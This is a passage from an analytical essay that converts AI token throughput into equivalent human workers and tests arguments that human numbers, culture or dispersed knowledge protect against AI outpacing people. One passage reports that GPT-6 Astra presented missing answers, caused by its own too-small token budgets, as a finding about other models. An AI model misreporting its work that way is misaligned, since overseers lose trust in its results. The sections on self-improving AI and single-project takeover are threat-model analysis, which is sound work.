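The rest comes from how little computation GPT-5 used per token. A person thinking at 380 words a minute takes about an eighth of a second per token, and at the assumed rate the brain would perform about 120 trillion operations in that time. GPT-5 needed between 1/200 and 1/1,200 as many operations per token.

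Counting by brains assumes that an AI doing a person's work will need about as much computing as a person's brain, and nobody knows how much that is. GPT-5 did some tasks with far less and couldn't do others with any amount. The method made more sense when no AI could do the work in question, as when Karnofsky wrote in 2022, because there was nothing else to measure. Where an AI can already do a task, its measured token use is the better guide.

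### What one agent does in an hour

An agent that writes 60 tokens a second produces 216,000 tokens an hour. If an hour of human work takes 100,000 tokens, the agent does 2.2 hours of work in that time, and if it takes 1 million, the agent does 0.2 hours. The same calculation for other speeds gives:

| Tokens per second | Tokens written in an hour | Human work done, at 100,000 tokens per human hour | Human work done, at 1 million |
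|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 72,000 | 43 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 60 | 216,000 | 2 hours 10 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 180 | 648,000 | 6 hours 29 minutes | 39 minutes |

If the agent at 60 tokens a second never stopped, it would do between 5 and 52 hours of human work a day, or the output of between two thirds of an employee and six and a half employees. In practice it would do less, because it spends some time waiting for tools.

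The same rates are relevant to the 33 to 171 million frontier agents, which together run for as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees work. On GPT-5's figures, an agent could do a fifth as much work in an hour as a person, or twice as much.

### Newer token counts

GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and later measurements suggest that the number of tokens per human hour varies too much to be given as a single figure. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 real software problems, four times each. On average, Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. Of the four runs on a problem, the one that used the most tokens typically used twice as many as the one that used the fewest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many.

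These totals include everything the agent read, which made up most of the cost, and they count text again each time the agent reread it at a later step. Dividing such totals by Epoch AI's 240,000 tokens a day therefore doesn't give a valid number of human workers. In SemiAnalysis's coding sessions, the median request is almost all input, so a forecaster who counted the input as work would overstate the workforce about 320-fold.

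Software developers had also estimated how long each problem would take a person. Bai and colleagues found that these estimates only weakly predicted token use, with a rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 would mean that the two orderings agreed perfectly. About 7 percent of the problems rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. The models' predictions of their own token use were consistently too low.

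On a given problem, accuracy rose slightly from the run that used the fewest tokens to the next smallest run, then levelled off. In the runs that used many more tokens, the agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. A conversion that gives every token the same value would count this repetition as the work of additional staff.

O’Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest current models, generated almost four times as many tokens as the median model in Artificial Analysis's tests. Each task took 45 minutes and cost $26.54 on average. At the model's price of $40 per million output tokens, that would buy at most about 660,000 tokens. Converting this into a number of human workers would require knowing how long people take on the same tasks.

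But newer models don't always take longer. OpenAI reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer programs, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent and took roughly 40 minutes per task in simulated timings, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 percent and took roughly 75 minutes.

### Longer tasks may cost more per hour

GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that would take a software engineer an hour. At $10 per million output tokens, that came to between $1 and $10, compared with $50 to $100 for the engineer. Epoch AI took this as a strong reason for companies to use AI wherever it could do the work. However, the price of an hour's worth of AI work may rise with the length of the task, in which case a given set of chips could replace fewer workers.

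In December 2025, Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* used METR's data to calculate what it costs to have an agent do work that would take a person an hour. METR measures an agent by its time horizon, which is how long a task takes people when the agent has a 50 percent chance of completing it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to the agent's chance of success on tasks of different lengths. Ord divided the budget an agent needed to reach a given horizon by the length of that horizon.

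By this measure GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour, Ord's figure for a human engineer, on two-hour tasks. Another OpenAI model, o3, cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. If GPT-5's prices were proportional to the computing it used, chips that could do the work of nine engineers on 45-minute tasks would do the work of only one on two-hour tasks.

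The figures are probably too high. METR estimated the prices of the OpenAI models from those of o1, an older model, and Ord suspects that the true costs were several times lower. The budget is also the most an agent may spend on any one task, so it has to cover the hardest tasks the agent solves. Most tasks use less, so dividing the budget by the length of a middling task overstates the price of an ordinary hour of work.

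Ord calls the evidence for rising hourly costs moderate, and it concerns models at the limit of their ability. If software tasks followed the 13-fold yearly fall in the price of a given level of performance, a cost of $120 an hour would drop to about $9 an hour after one year. Worker counts are therefore most likely to be too high for the longest tasks the newest models can do, and the error for any given task should shrink over time.

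### Failures and checking

At its 50 percent horizon, an agent fails half of its tasks. If failed attempts use as much compute as successful ones and someone can tell which is which, each finished task takes two attempts on average, which halves the number of workers. Failed attempts can use more compute than successful ones. On the 100 problems that every model failed, Kimi K2 used about 2 million more tokens per problem than on the 230 that every model solved, while GPT-5 used less than half a million more. Bai and colleagues suggest that models lack a reliable way to recognise a hopeless task and stop.

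Telling good work from bad takes people's time as well. Suppose a person checks everything the agent does and redoes whatever it gets wrong. The time saved is then:

**time saved = success rate × time the task takes a person − time to check**

For a task that takes a person an hour to do and 15 minutes to check, an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time saves an average of 39 minutes of human work, and one that succeeds half the time saves 15. At a 25 percent success rate, an agent saves no time, however cheap its tokens are. On such tasks, 7 million digital workers would need 1.75 million people to check their output.

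Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a case from February in which checking the AI's work took more effort than using the AI saved. The researcher Anson Ho asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article from data he supplied, then gave it about forty comments over two rounds. The result still had so many small errors that he preferred to start from scratch.

People waste effort too, and a fair exchange rate between agents and human workers has to include that waste. The Decoder reports on METR's comparison of human and AI costs in a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Interviews with two leading contributors and an estimate by an AI model both suggested that people spent about 16 hours on each one-percent gain in speed, mostly on ideas that didn't work. At $150 an hour, METR estimated the cost at about $2,500 per percentage point, though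 it considers the number very uncertain. METR let each of six AI models spend up to $10,000 on the same problem. A model that spent the full amount would have needed a gain of about 4 percent to match people at that price. According to The Decoder, agents have made only small contributions so far.

### What current agents can replace

In 2025, agents could replace very few people on whole projects. Scale AI tested them on 240 freelance jobs that clients had paid people to do, and the best agent completed 2.5 percent to an acceptable standard. Those jobs accounted for $1,720 of the $143,991 that the freelancers had earned, or about 1.2 percent.

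Current models do much better, but they still fall short in the most direct comparison with employees. In October 2026, according to Stewart, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work and judged the results by the standards it applies to staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision.

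A model that scores 65 percent hasn't necessarily done 65 percent of a worker's job, because it may have met the easy requirements and missed the hard ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a finding about those models' abilities. Most of the experiment may have been sound, but someone who understood it had to notice the mistake before anyone could use the conclusion.

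In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested these two new models and four others in November, and still none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are the two highest-scoring models on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities.

Results from simulated workplaces are similar. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 percent of nine-hour workdays in which duties changed and the agent had to follow company rules. Thirteen of the 18 models completed fewer than 20 percent, so the worker count for this kind of job depends heavily on which model the chips are running. Some of the difficulty is in finding the relevant material. In *WorkWorlds* (2026), agents met 76.7 percent of the criteria when experts had prepared the materials for a task, and 68 percent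 when the agents had everything an employee in that role could see.

In some expert work, though, AI is already ahead. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested one part of AI research, designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. They recruited 24 experts and gave each of eight problems to at least two of them. Experts and models had the same limit of 40 hours of computing on one H100 and the same AI coding agent to run their experiments. The best expert on each problem needed 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same result (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run by the model cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

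The 2.3 means that Opus 5.5 reached the expert's result in less than half the time on the same chip. It isn't a number of workers, because a second expert of the same ability would not have made the chip any faster. The thirtieth is closer to an exchange rate, since the money for one expert would pay for thirty runs. But thirty runs would also need thirty times the computing for experiments.

These results are compatible because the tasks differ. Each TasteVal problem came with a fixed goal and a numerical score, and Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback that a computer could check. At Epoch AI, too, the models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that required judgement or picking up a style from examples. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks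 done on a computer, but adds that such tasks are only part of most jobs.

### Why the tasks have to be stated

Most jobs mix tasks that AI does cheaply, tasks that it does expensively and tasks that it can't do. Take an invented job with an eight-hour day:

- four hours of programming, at 100,000 tokens an hour
- three hours of writing reports, at 1 million tokens an hour
- one hour of meeting clients, which the AI can't do

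The AI needs 3.4 million tokens for the seven hours it can handle. OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day would therefore give any of the following answers:

| Stated tasks | Workers |
|---|---|
| Programming only | 24 million |
| Reports only | 2.4 million |
| The seven hours of programming and reports | 5.6 million |
| The whole job, with no people | 0 |

If people met the clients, the chips could support 5.6 million of these jobs, and the meetings would occupy 700,000 people full-time. Each person would then do the work of eight. An employer might dismiss the other seven or take on eight times as many clients, and the number of digital workers doesn't determine which.

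The average depends mostly on the tasks that use the most tokens. Reports take up three of the seven hours but nearly 90 percent of the tokens, so halving the tokens needed for programming would barely change the 5.6 million, while halving those needed for reports would raise it to 10 million.

Any list of tasks also goes out of date. Ho expects people to move to tasks that AI still does badly. If Claude wrote better podcast questions than Epoch AI's staff, for instance, the hard part of their job would become asking good follow-up questions during the recording. An AI that could do everything on this year's list might still not replace them, because they would be doing other tasks by then.

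Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task from its evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. The average of 65 percent understates how much of Epoch AI's work AI can do, because it covers only work that AI had not yet taken over.

Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks involved in AI research and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. Converting the list into a number of researchers would also require knowing how many hours people spend on each task and how many tokens an AI needs for it. If even one task were rated 0, the job would still need people.

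## Arguments from human numbers, with AI labour counted the same way

Arguments from human numbers come in three main versions. The simplest is that billions of people can outdo any AI. The second is that human power comes from culture and cooperation, so a clever machine on its own would achieve little. The third is that progress comes from many separate contributors, so no single project can get far ahead of the rest. All three look different if we count running AI instances the way we count people.

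### Billions of people against any AI

The headcount argument usually appears as a question or an aside, but Epoch AI gives an economic version of it alongside its estimate of 7 million digital workers at OpenAI:

1. The size of the workforce limits how fast an economy can grow.
2. The world's working population is at least a hundred times larger than 7 million.
3. So 7 million digital workers could not cause explosive growth, even if they could do everything that people do.

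This comparison of workers with workers was right for 2025, but its result depends on which people it includes. Epoch AI also estimates that the leading AI companies had about 10,000 employees in total, not all of them researchers. If all 7 million digital workers could do AI research, they would have outnumbered those employees by 700 to one.

The claim that sheer numbers protect humanity needs a total for everyone. At 380 words a minute, the rate of inner speech that Epoch AI uses, a person thinks about 30,400 tokens an hour:

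**8.2 billion people × 16 waking hours × 30,400 tokens an hour = 4 quadrillion tokens a day**

In mid-2025 Google's models processed 980 trillion tokens a month, or about 33 trillion a day, which is less than 1 percent of the human total. By May 2026 they were processing more than 3.2 quadrillion (3,200 trillion) a month, seven times as many as a year earlier, according to Google's *I/O 2026* (2026). TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) reports that China's models processed more than 500 trillion tokens a day in June.

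| AI tokens processed | Per day | Share of the human total |
|---|---|---|
| Google, all products, mid-2025 | 33 trillion | 0.8% |
| Google, all products, May 2026 | 107 trillion | 2.7% |
| China, narrower count, June 2026 | 175 trillion | 4.4% |
| ByteDance, June 2026 | 180 trillion | 4.5% |
| China, broader count, June 2026 | 500 trillion | 12.5% |

The two counts for China come from *激增1400倍的Token背后，中国大模型正在悄悄改变什么？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网. The narrower one is an official count of core services. It is smaller than the figure ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, gives for its own models, so the official count and ByteDance's figure must cover different things.

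Mixing such counts can also exaggerate growth. Jiang (2026), in *‘Token economy’ emerging as AI use soars in China, experts tell conference*, reports that China's daily total was above 140 trillion tokens in March. The narrower count for June is 25 percent higher than that, and the broader count is more than 250 percent higher, though some of the larger increase may come from the change of definition.

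American companies' figures are even harder to compare. 虎嗅网's *Token正在成为AI经济学的新尺度，但我们还不会统计它* (2026), a Chinese article on the problem of counting tokens, points out that only 28 trillion of Google's 107 trillion tokens a day went through its API, the service that lets other companies' programs call its models. OpenAI has published only an API figure, about 22 trillion a day in April. Adding that to Google's full total and China's broader count gives about 630 trillion tokens a day, or 16 percent of the human total. This excludes ChatGPT and all of Anthropic's models.

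Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that Google's API traffic reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October, up from 19 billion in May. If Google's other products grew at the same rate, its total reached about 180 trillion tokens a day.

These totals overstate AI output because they include text that the models read, often the same text at every step. If models wrote one in ten of the 630 trillion tokens (an invented share), their output was 1.6 percent of the human total. If all the traffic resembled the coding sessions in SemiAnalysis's benchmark, their output was about 0.05 percent of the human total.

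A large token count also does not mean that AI is doing much valuable work. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that such counts mainly measure computing effort. At their July rate, ByteDance's models earned about $4 billion a year, or roughly 6 cents per million tokens, while OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5. Much of ByteDance's traffic may earn almost nothing. 凤凰网科技's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026) repeats a report that ByteDance's Doubao app has more than 200 million daily users but brings in less than a million yuan (about $140,000) a day.

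### Comparing capacity with capacity

The human total has a flaw of its own. It assumes that everyone on Earth, including infants, thinks in words at full speed from waking to sleeping. It is therefore an estimate of what people could produce, and the fair comparison is with what the chips could produce. Li and Bye estimate how many agents could run on the chips made from 2025 through 2027. If each agent wrote 20 tokens a second without stopping, it would produce 1.7 million tokens a day, or as many as 3.6 people:

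| Agents on those chips | Tokens written per day | Share of the human total |
|---|---|---|
| 33 million on frontier models | 57 trillion | 1.4% |
| 171 million on frontier models | 295 trillion | 7.4% |
| 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.3 quadrillion | 82% |

At 30 tokens a second, the speed Nvidia probably assumed when counting agents per chip, the DeepSeek agents would write 4.9 quadrillion tokens a day and exceed the human total, though time spent waiting for tools would reduce their output. The human total is just as uncertain. At 4,200 words a minute, the rate for inner speech expanded to full sentences, it rises elevenfold to 44 quadrillion.

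So the premise that people do more thinking than AI is true by a wide margin in 2026. By the end of 2027, it could be false if nearly all chips were used to run agents on cheap models, but it would still be true if those agents ran on frontier models.

The premise is weaker when the comparison covers only people who can do a particular kind of work. The 100 million knowledge workers in the United States produce about 24 trillion tokens of thought in an eight-hour day, less than half of what even 33 million frontier agents could write. Finished work is a better measure than tokens. If the frontier agents used as many tokens as GPT-5 does on software tasks, they could do the work of 7 million to 370 million people, counting only tasks the agents are able to do.

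A side with far more workers can still lose. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a four-month game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from strong young players.

### How long a lead in numbers could last

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that any human lead in research will be short-lived once AI labour is of comparable size. Human research grows by less than 5 percent a year. They estimate that AI's "cognitive labour" grows about 25-fold a year, based on combined growth in computing for training, computing for running models and the efficiency of algorithms. A 25-fold rise is an increase of 2,400 percent, or 600 times a growth rate of 4 percent, hence their claim that AI labour is growing more than 500 times as fast.

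Suppose AI does 1 unit of research in a year when people do 100. The table shows what happens at their rate, and at the 4.6-fold rate at which Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents had grown in a year:

| Year | Human research | AI research, growing 25-fold a year | AI research, growing 4.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 104 | 25 | 5 |
| 2 | 108 | 625 | 21 |
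| 3 | 112 | 15,625 | 97 |
| 4 | 117 | 390,625 | 448 |

At the faster rate, AI would overtake people in about a year and a half. The total would rise by 28 percent in the first year, when AI was still a small part of it, and then almost sixfold in the second. At the slower rate, AI would overtake people early in the fourth year.

However, the figure of 500 compares unlike things. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat a better model or a more efficient algorithm as additional AI labour, but they count only the number of human researchers, even though researchers also get faster computers and better software every year. A consistent comparison could count only the number of workers on both sides. For AI, that means instances of a fixed model, so the 4.6-fold rate is the closer guide. Or the comparison could include better tools on both sides. If tools made each researcher 30 percent more productive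 every year (an invented figure), human research would grow by 35 percent a year, and AI research would grow about 70 times as fast, instead of 600.

But the same correction delays the date at which AI overtakes people by only about seven weeks. The date depends much more on AI's growth rate and whether that rate continues. The components of that rate also depend on one another. If better algorithms became harder to find, investors would probably buy fewer chips.

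Treating research as a single quantity creates a more serious problem. If AI could do only the tasks that take up 20 percent of a researcher's time, doing them a thousand times as fast would raise the researcher's output by at most 25 percent, because the other 80 percent would take as long as before. The units of AI research in the table can replace human units only if AI can do nearly all the tasks in research. If it can, correcting the human count gives people a few more weeks or months.

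Better tools also make it harder to separate human labour from AI labour. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) points out that the bar for "human-level" changes as tools improve, since AI agents compete with people who have the latest AI tools. An AI that made pictures on its own would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist with an image generator in late 2022. If people control all the AI labour in the table, its growth adds to human power instead of competing with it.

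### Faster, more numerous or better

Adding up tokens treats a fast instance, a large group of slow ones and a cleverer model as interchangeable. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three ways in which a system could far exceed human minds:

- **Speed superintelligence** does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, Bostrom writes, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
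- **Collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group or system across many general fields.
- **Quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and much cleverer, somewhat as people are cleverer than chimpanzees.

Current instances write at roughly 2 to 21 times the speed of human inner speech, which is a long way from Bostrom's 10,000. Extra chips can supply many more instances, and this helps most with the collective form. Copying a model cannot make it cleverer, so if one instance lacks an idea that a proof needs, a million instances may all lack it. (They may also find it, if the model has a small chance of doing so on each attempt.)

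The headcount argument applies only to the collective form. If a single fast or very clever system could do something that no number of people could, having more people would not help. Bostrom thinks any of the three forms could eventually build the other two, so even a real advantage in numbers might not last. A group that can do enough research can develop a better model, which can then find cheaper ways to run copies of itself.

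### The collective brain

In his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet argues against the idea that an AI could design a better AI, which would design a still better one, until the result far surpassed humanity. Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, quotes his summary, and Mind Matters (2018) quotes the passage about individual brains. Put together, the argument runs:

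1. What a mind can do depends on its body, its surroundings, other people and their culture.
2. Most human intelligence is stored outside the brain, in civilisation.
3. Billions of human brains have existed, and none has designed a greater intelligence on its own.
4. An AI with a mind like one person's could not do so either, and progress will keep coming from civilisation as a whole.

In the third premise, Chollet counts people and AI differently, giving humanity billions of attempts at designing an intelligence and AI only one. A company that can run a million instances can make a million attempts at once, and the instances can build on each other's results. Also, almost none of those billions of people tried to design an intelligence, and before the twentieth century they had no computers.

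Grace makes a more careful case for the same general view. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, with Bob, an average American who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from other people's discoveries and the systems through which they cooperate. Grace argues that intelligence makes much less difference within one society, and that today's geniuses live much as other people do.

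So we should not expect a somewhat superhuman AI to match a whole society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though it hired John von Neumann, one of the century's most gifted mathematicians. Grace writes that someone who expects a slightly cleverer mind to build better weapons alone is off by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

However, her conclusion has an exception for an AI the size of a society. The 33 to 171 million frontier agents would make 330 to 1,710 groups of a hundred thousand. Most of the Manhattan Project's workers built and ran factories, which a language model cannot do, so these groups could replace only its scientists, engineers and office staff. Still, an AI company would have the factor of a hundred thousand in numbers that a single machine lacks.

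A collective brain needs connections as well as numbers. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that inventions accumulate when people are numerous and well connected enough to learn from one another. He imagines two populations, Geniuses and Butterflies. A Genius has a 1 in 10 chance of thinking of a certain invention in a lifetime and has one friend to learn from. A Butterfly has a 1 in 1,000 chance and has ten friends. Anyone whose friend has the invention learns it half the time.

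Let *a* be the chance of inventing it alone, *n* the number of friends and *f* the chance of learning it from a friend who has it. The share of the population that ends up with the invention, *p*, then satisfies:

**p = 1 − (1 − a) × (1 − f × p)ⁿ**

*p* is 18 percent for the Geniuses and 99.9 percent for the Butterflies. Without friends, the shares would be 10 percent and 0.1 percent, so in this example being well connected matters far more than being clever.

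The historical evidence is disputed. Henrich's best-known case is Tasmania, where rising seas cut the inhabitants off from Australia more than ten thousand years ago and they gradually lost bone tools and other technology. Vaesen and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute both Henrich's explanation of this loss and the wider claim that larger populations had more complex tools. Henrich's equation shows how sharing could matter, but it doesn't establish how much it did.

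### Do instances keep what they learn?

Each new copy of a model starts with everything the model learned in training, including much of what humanity has written down. But today's models normally don't change their weights while running. If an instance discovers during a task that a supplier's catalogue has the wrong part numbers, the discovery stays in its context and disappears when the session ends, unless the instance or someone else saves it. Without a shared record, a million instances lack the social ties that spread inventions in Henrich's example, and each may have to find the same mistake again.

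Instances can pass on discoveries in two main ways. One is to write them in notes, code or shared files that other instances read. This takes seconds, but every reader has to process the text, and there may be far more of it than one instance can read. If a million instances each left 1,000 tokens of notes a day, they would produce a billion tokens. A context of a million tokens could hold a thousandth of that, so a person or program would have to decide which notes were worth reading. Human scientists have the same problem and rely on editors, textbooks and search engines.

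The other way is to train the next model on what earlier instances found, which gives the knowledge to every new copy at once. Epoch AI expects that if millions of digital workers learned on the job and shared what they learned, AI would accumulate knowledge much faster than people do. TechNode reports that, according to industry representatives in China, model updates now come every four to six weeks, down from about every three months. But an update need not include anything that instances learned at work, and customers may refuse to let a developer train on their confidential files.

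Some human knowledge is also hard to get from text. Grace mentions the habits and customs people pick up by living among others, and the solutions built into factory machinery, which even the factory's owner may not be able to explain. She thinks AI systems could learn from these sources too if people gave them the same access. Her best guess is that AI will easily surpass people at drawing on humanity's information and at coordinating.

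The premise that power comes from shared and accumulated knowledge therefore still holds, and it applies to AI as well. But the assumption that an AI must be a solitary mind is wrong. A single instance that starts from nothing and leaves no record would be as limited as Chollet and Grace suggest, but a large population of instances would not be, provided that someone saves what they find and selects the useful part.

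Chollet has another argument that does not depend on counting minds. He holds that science advances at a roughly steady pace even though the number of scientists keeps growing, because each discovery makes the next one harder and other bottlenecks appear. If so, a large increase in AI labour would produce a smaller increase in progress. The same bottlenecks would slow people with AI tools just as much, so the argument supports expecting slower change but not a human advantage.

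### Many separate contributors

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic argument that no central organisation can replace many separate people. Much useful knowledge, he wrote, concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper may earn a living by knowing which cargo ships are about to sail half empty. A planning office could not collect all such facts before they went out of date. Prices let people act on them without anyone knowing them all. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users use less of it, although most never learn what caused the shortage.

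The economist Robin Hanson made a related argument about AI in a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky thought that a single project might find a few deep insights, build an AI that could improve itself, and overtake the rest of the world. Hanson's reasons for doubting this, combined with Hayek's point, give the following argument:

1. Most progress comes from a great many innovations, few of which matter much individually.
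2. Different people and firms find them, often using knowledge that others lack.
3. Innovations spread through trade, copying and leaks.
4. So no single project is likely to outgrow everyone else combined.

Events since then give the third premise some support. 观察者网 reports that Chinese models' share of the tokens on OpenRouter rose from 6 percent in early 2025 to 61.5 percent in July 2026, though OpenRouter's customers are mainly independent developers and don't represent the whole market. Revenue is much more concentrated. 虎嗅网 reports that by the end of July, Anthropic and OpenAI together were earning more than $100 billion a year, compared with $4 billion for ByteDance's models. American companies led in revenue and Chinese ones in OpenRouter tokens, which at least shows that no single company led by every measure.

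Instances of one model can fit the second premise, because they share general knowledge but can have entirely different contexts. Suppose two shipping firms use the same model, and each gives an instance access to its bookings. Neither instance can know from training which ship has room tonight, but each can look it up for its own firm. Each then has the kind of local knowledge that Hayek described, and neither has the other's.

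An instance can use only what reaches it as text, images or other data. A foreman on the dock can also notice that a crew is tired or that a crane sounds wrong, but an instance gets that information only if someone installs a sensor or writes a report. Instances can have as good access as people to facts that already pass through a computer, but people keep an advantage with other facts as long as they are the ones present.

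Hayek's point about central planning also holds for a company that runs millions of instances. If 33 million agents each had 142,000 tokens of context, the median input in the AgentX sessions, together they would hold 4.7 trillion tokens, and no instance could read more than a tiny fraction of them. The company would have to let its instances make many decisions locally and exchange short messages or prices, much as people do in a market.

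For the same reason, "a single project" is a misleading unit. In 2008 it suggested a small team with one machine. A project with ten million instances has more contributors than any research organisation in history, and if customers gave it access to their records, they would also have a great deal of local knowledge. Hanson's conclusion is most likely to hold if several companies have models of similar quality, ideas leak between them, and customers keep their records private. If one company had most of the chips and most of the access, its own instances could supply the many separate innovations that Hanson expected from the rest of the world.

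Even where his conclusion holds, it protects people less than it seems to, because it concerns only whether one project gets ahead of the others, and the others could be AI projects too. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes such a world, in which the workers are software copies of human brains. He expects enormous numbers of these copies to compete in an open market. No single project takes over, and innovation stays widespread, but people can no longer earn a living by working and have to live on what they own.

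## Whether many copies add up as many people do

A count of instances gives the millionth copy the same weight as the first. The millionth may add less, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, repeat one another's research, and have to wait when one step depends on another. Large groups of people lose output in the same ways, so a fair comparison accounts for each of these losses in both groups.

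### Similar errors

When a group averages its judgements of one question, errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose all N members make errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two members' errors is r. At r = 0 the errors are unrelated, and at r = 1 they are identical. The average squared error of the group's answer is then (1 + (N − 1) × r) ÷ N times that of one member. A group of M members with independent errors would reduce it to 1 ÷ M. Setting the two equal gives the effective number:

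**effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r)**

If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of r = 0.1, a million copies judge one question about as well as 10 independent judges. A hundred copies do about as well as 9.2, so the other 999,900 add the equivalent of less than one judge.

Measured correlations between AI models' errors are much higher than 0.1. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o (a 2024 model), Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlations were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, averaging 0.77. Leaked answers don't explain this, because the average was 0.78 on the 414 questions that passed a check for leaks. The three models came from different companies, and copies of a single model would presumably make even more similar errors.

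For human forecasters, the paper cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. The formula gives:

| Forecasters | Correlation | Effective number of three | Effective number of an unlimited group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, low estimate | 0.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| People, high estimate | 0.3 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| AI models | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the human figures come from a 2014 study by Mannes and colleagues, not from the same 568 questions. A surprising event can push everyone's error in the same direction even if they thought about it independently, so a question set with more surprises produces higher correlations.

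Even on these figures, all 8.2 billion people would be equivalent to at most ten independent judges, and a random thousand would do almost as well.

Greater accuracy in each member can make up for more correlated errors across the group. Suppose one instance's typical error is half the size of a person's, so its squared error is a quarter as large. If the instances' errors have a correlation of 0.77, a huge group of them would reduce the squared error to 0.19 of one person's. A huge human crowd would reduce it to between 0.1 and 0.3, so the two groups would do about equally well.

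Better models may also be more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. If they guessed at random among three wrong answers, they would agree a third of the time. Agreement was substantially higher between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or underlying architecture. This agreement rate can't be used as the correlation in the formula above. Some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so accurate models may agree partly because they choose the same nearly correct answer.

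Shared weights are not the only cause of similarity. *Scaling Multi-Agent Systems with Prospect-State Propagation* (2026) tested two ways of organising simulated populations, both running on the open model Qwen3-32B with comparable token budgets:

| Design | Agents | Realism score | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaMAS | 100 | 81.8% | 43.2% |
| SaMAS | 500 | 82.0% | 33.3% |
| PspMAS | 100 | 82.9% | 61.9% |
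| PspMAS | 500 | 85.3% | 56.9% |

In the older design, SaMAS, using five times as many agents made the simulation barely more realistic and made the agents much more alike. The paper attributes this to repeated compression of information, which removed the differences between agents. PspMAS, the paper's own design, preserved more of those differences and gained more from the added agents.

The effective number applies to pooled judgements, not to separate tasks. If a million copies translate a different manual each, each with a 1 percent chance of a serious mistake, the expected number of bad translations is 10,000, whether or not the mistakes are correlated. Correlation makes the total less predictable, because a model that misreads one technical term may spoil every manual that uses it.

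Running more copies helps when they are searching for an answer that a computer can check. If each independent attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a proof, a thousand attempts have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one, and ten thousand are almost certain to. Failed attempts do no harm because the computer can reject them. A blind spot shared by all the copies reduces the chance of success, since it can make every attempt fail.

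### Duplicated research

A company that doubles its factories, workers and materials can make at least twice as many goods. But two research teams that do the same work produce little more than one, because a second copy of a blueprint adds nothing, as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Extra researchers help only to the extent that they can do different things.

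Economists often represent this loss with an exponent:

**rate of progress ∝ N^λ**

Economists often model the speed of research progress as proportional to N^λ, where N is the number of researchers and λ (lambda), the "stepping on toes" parameter, is usually between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 nobody duplicates anyone's work, and at λ = 0.5 a hundredfold increase in researchers makes progress ten times as fast.

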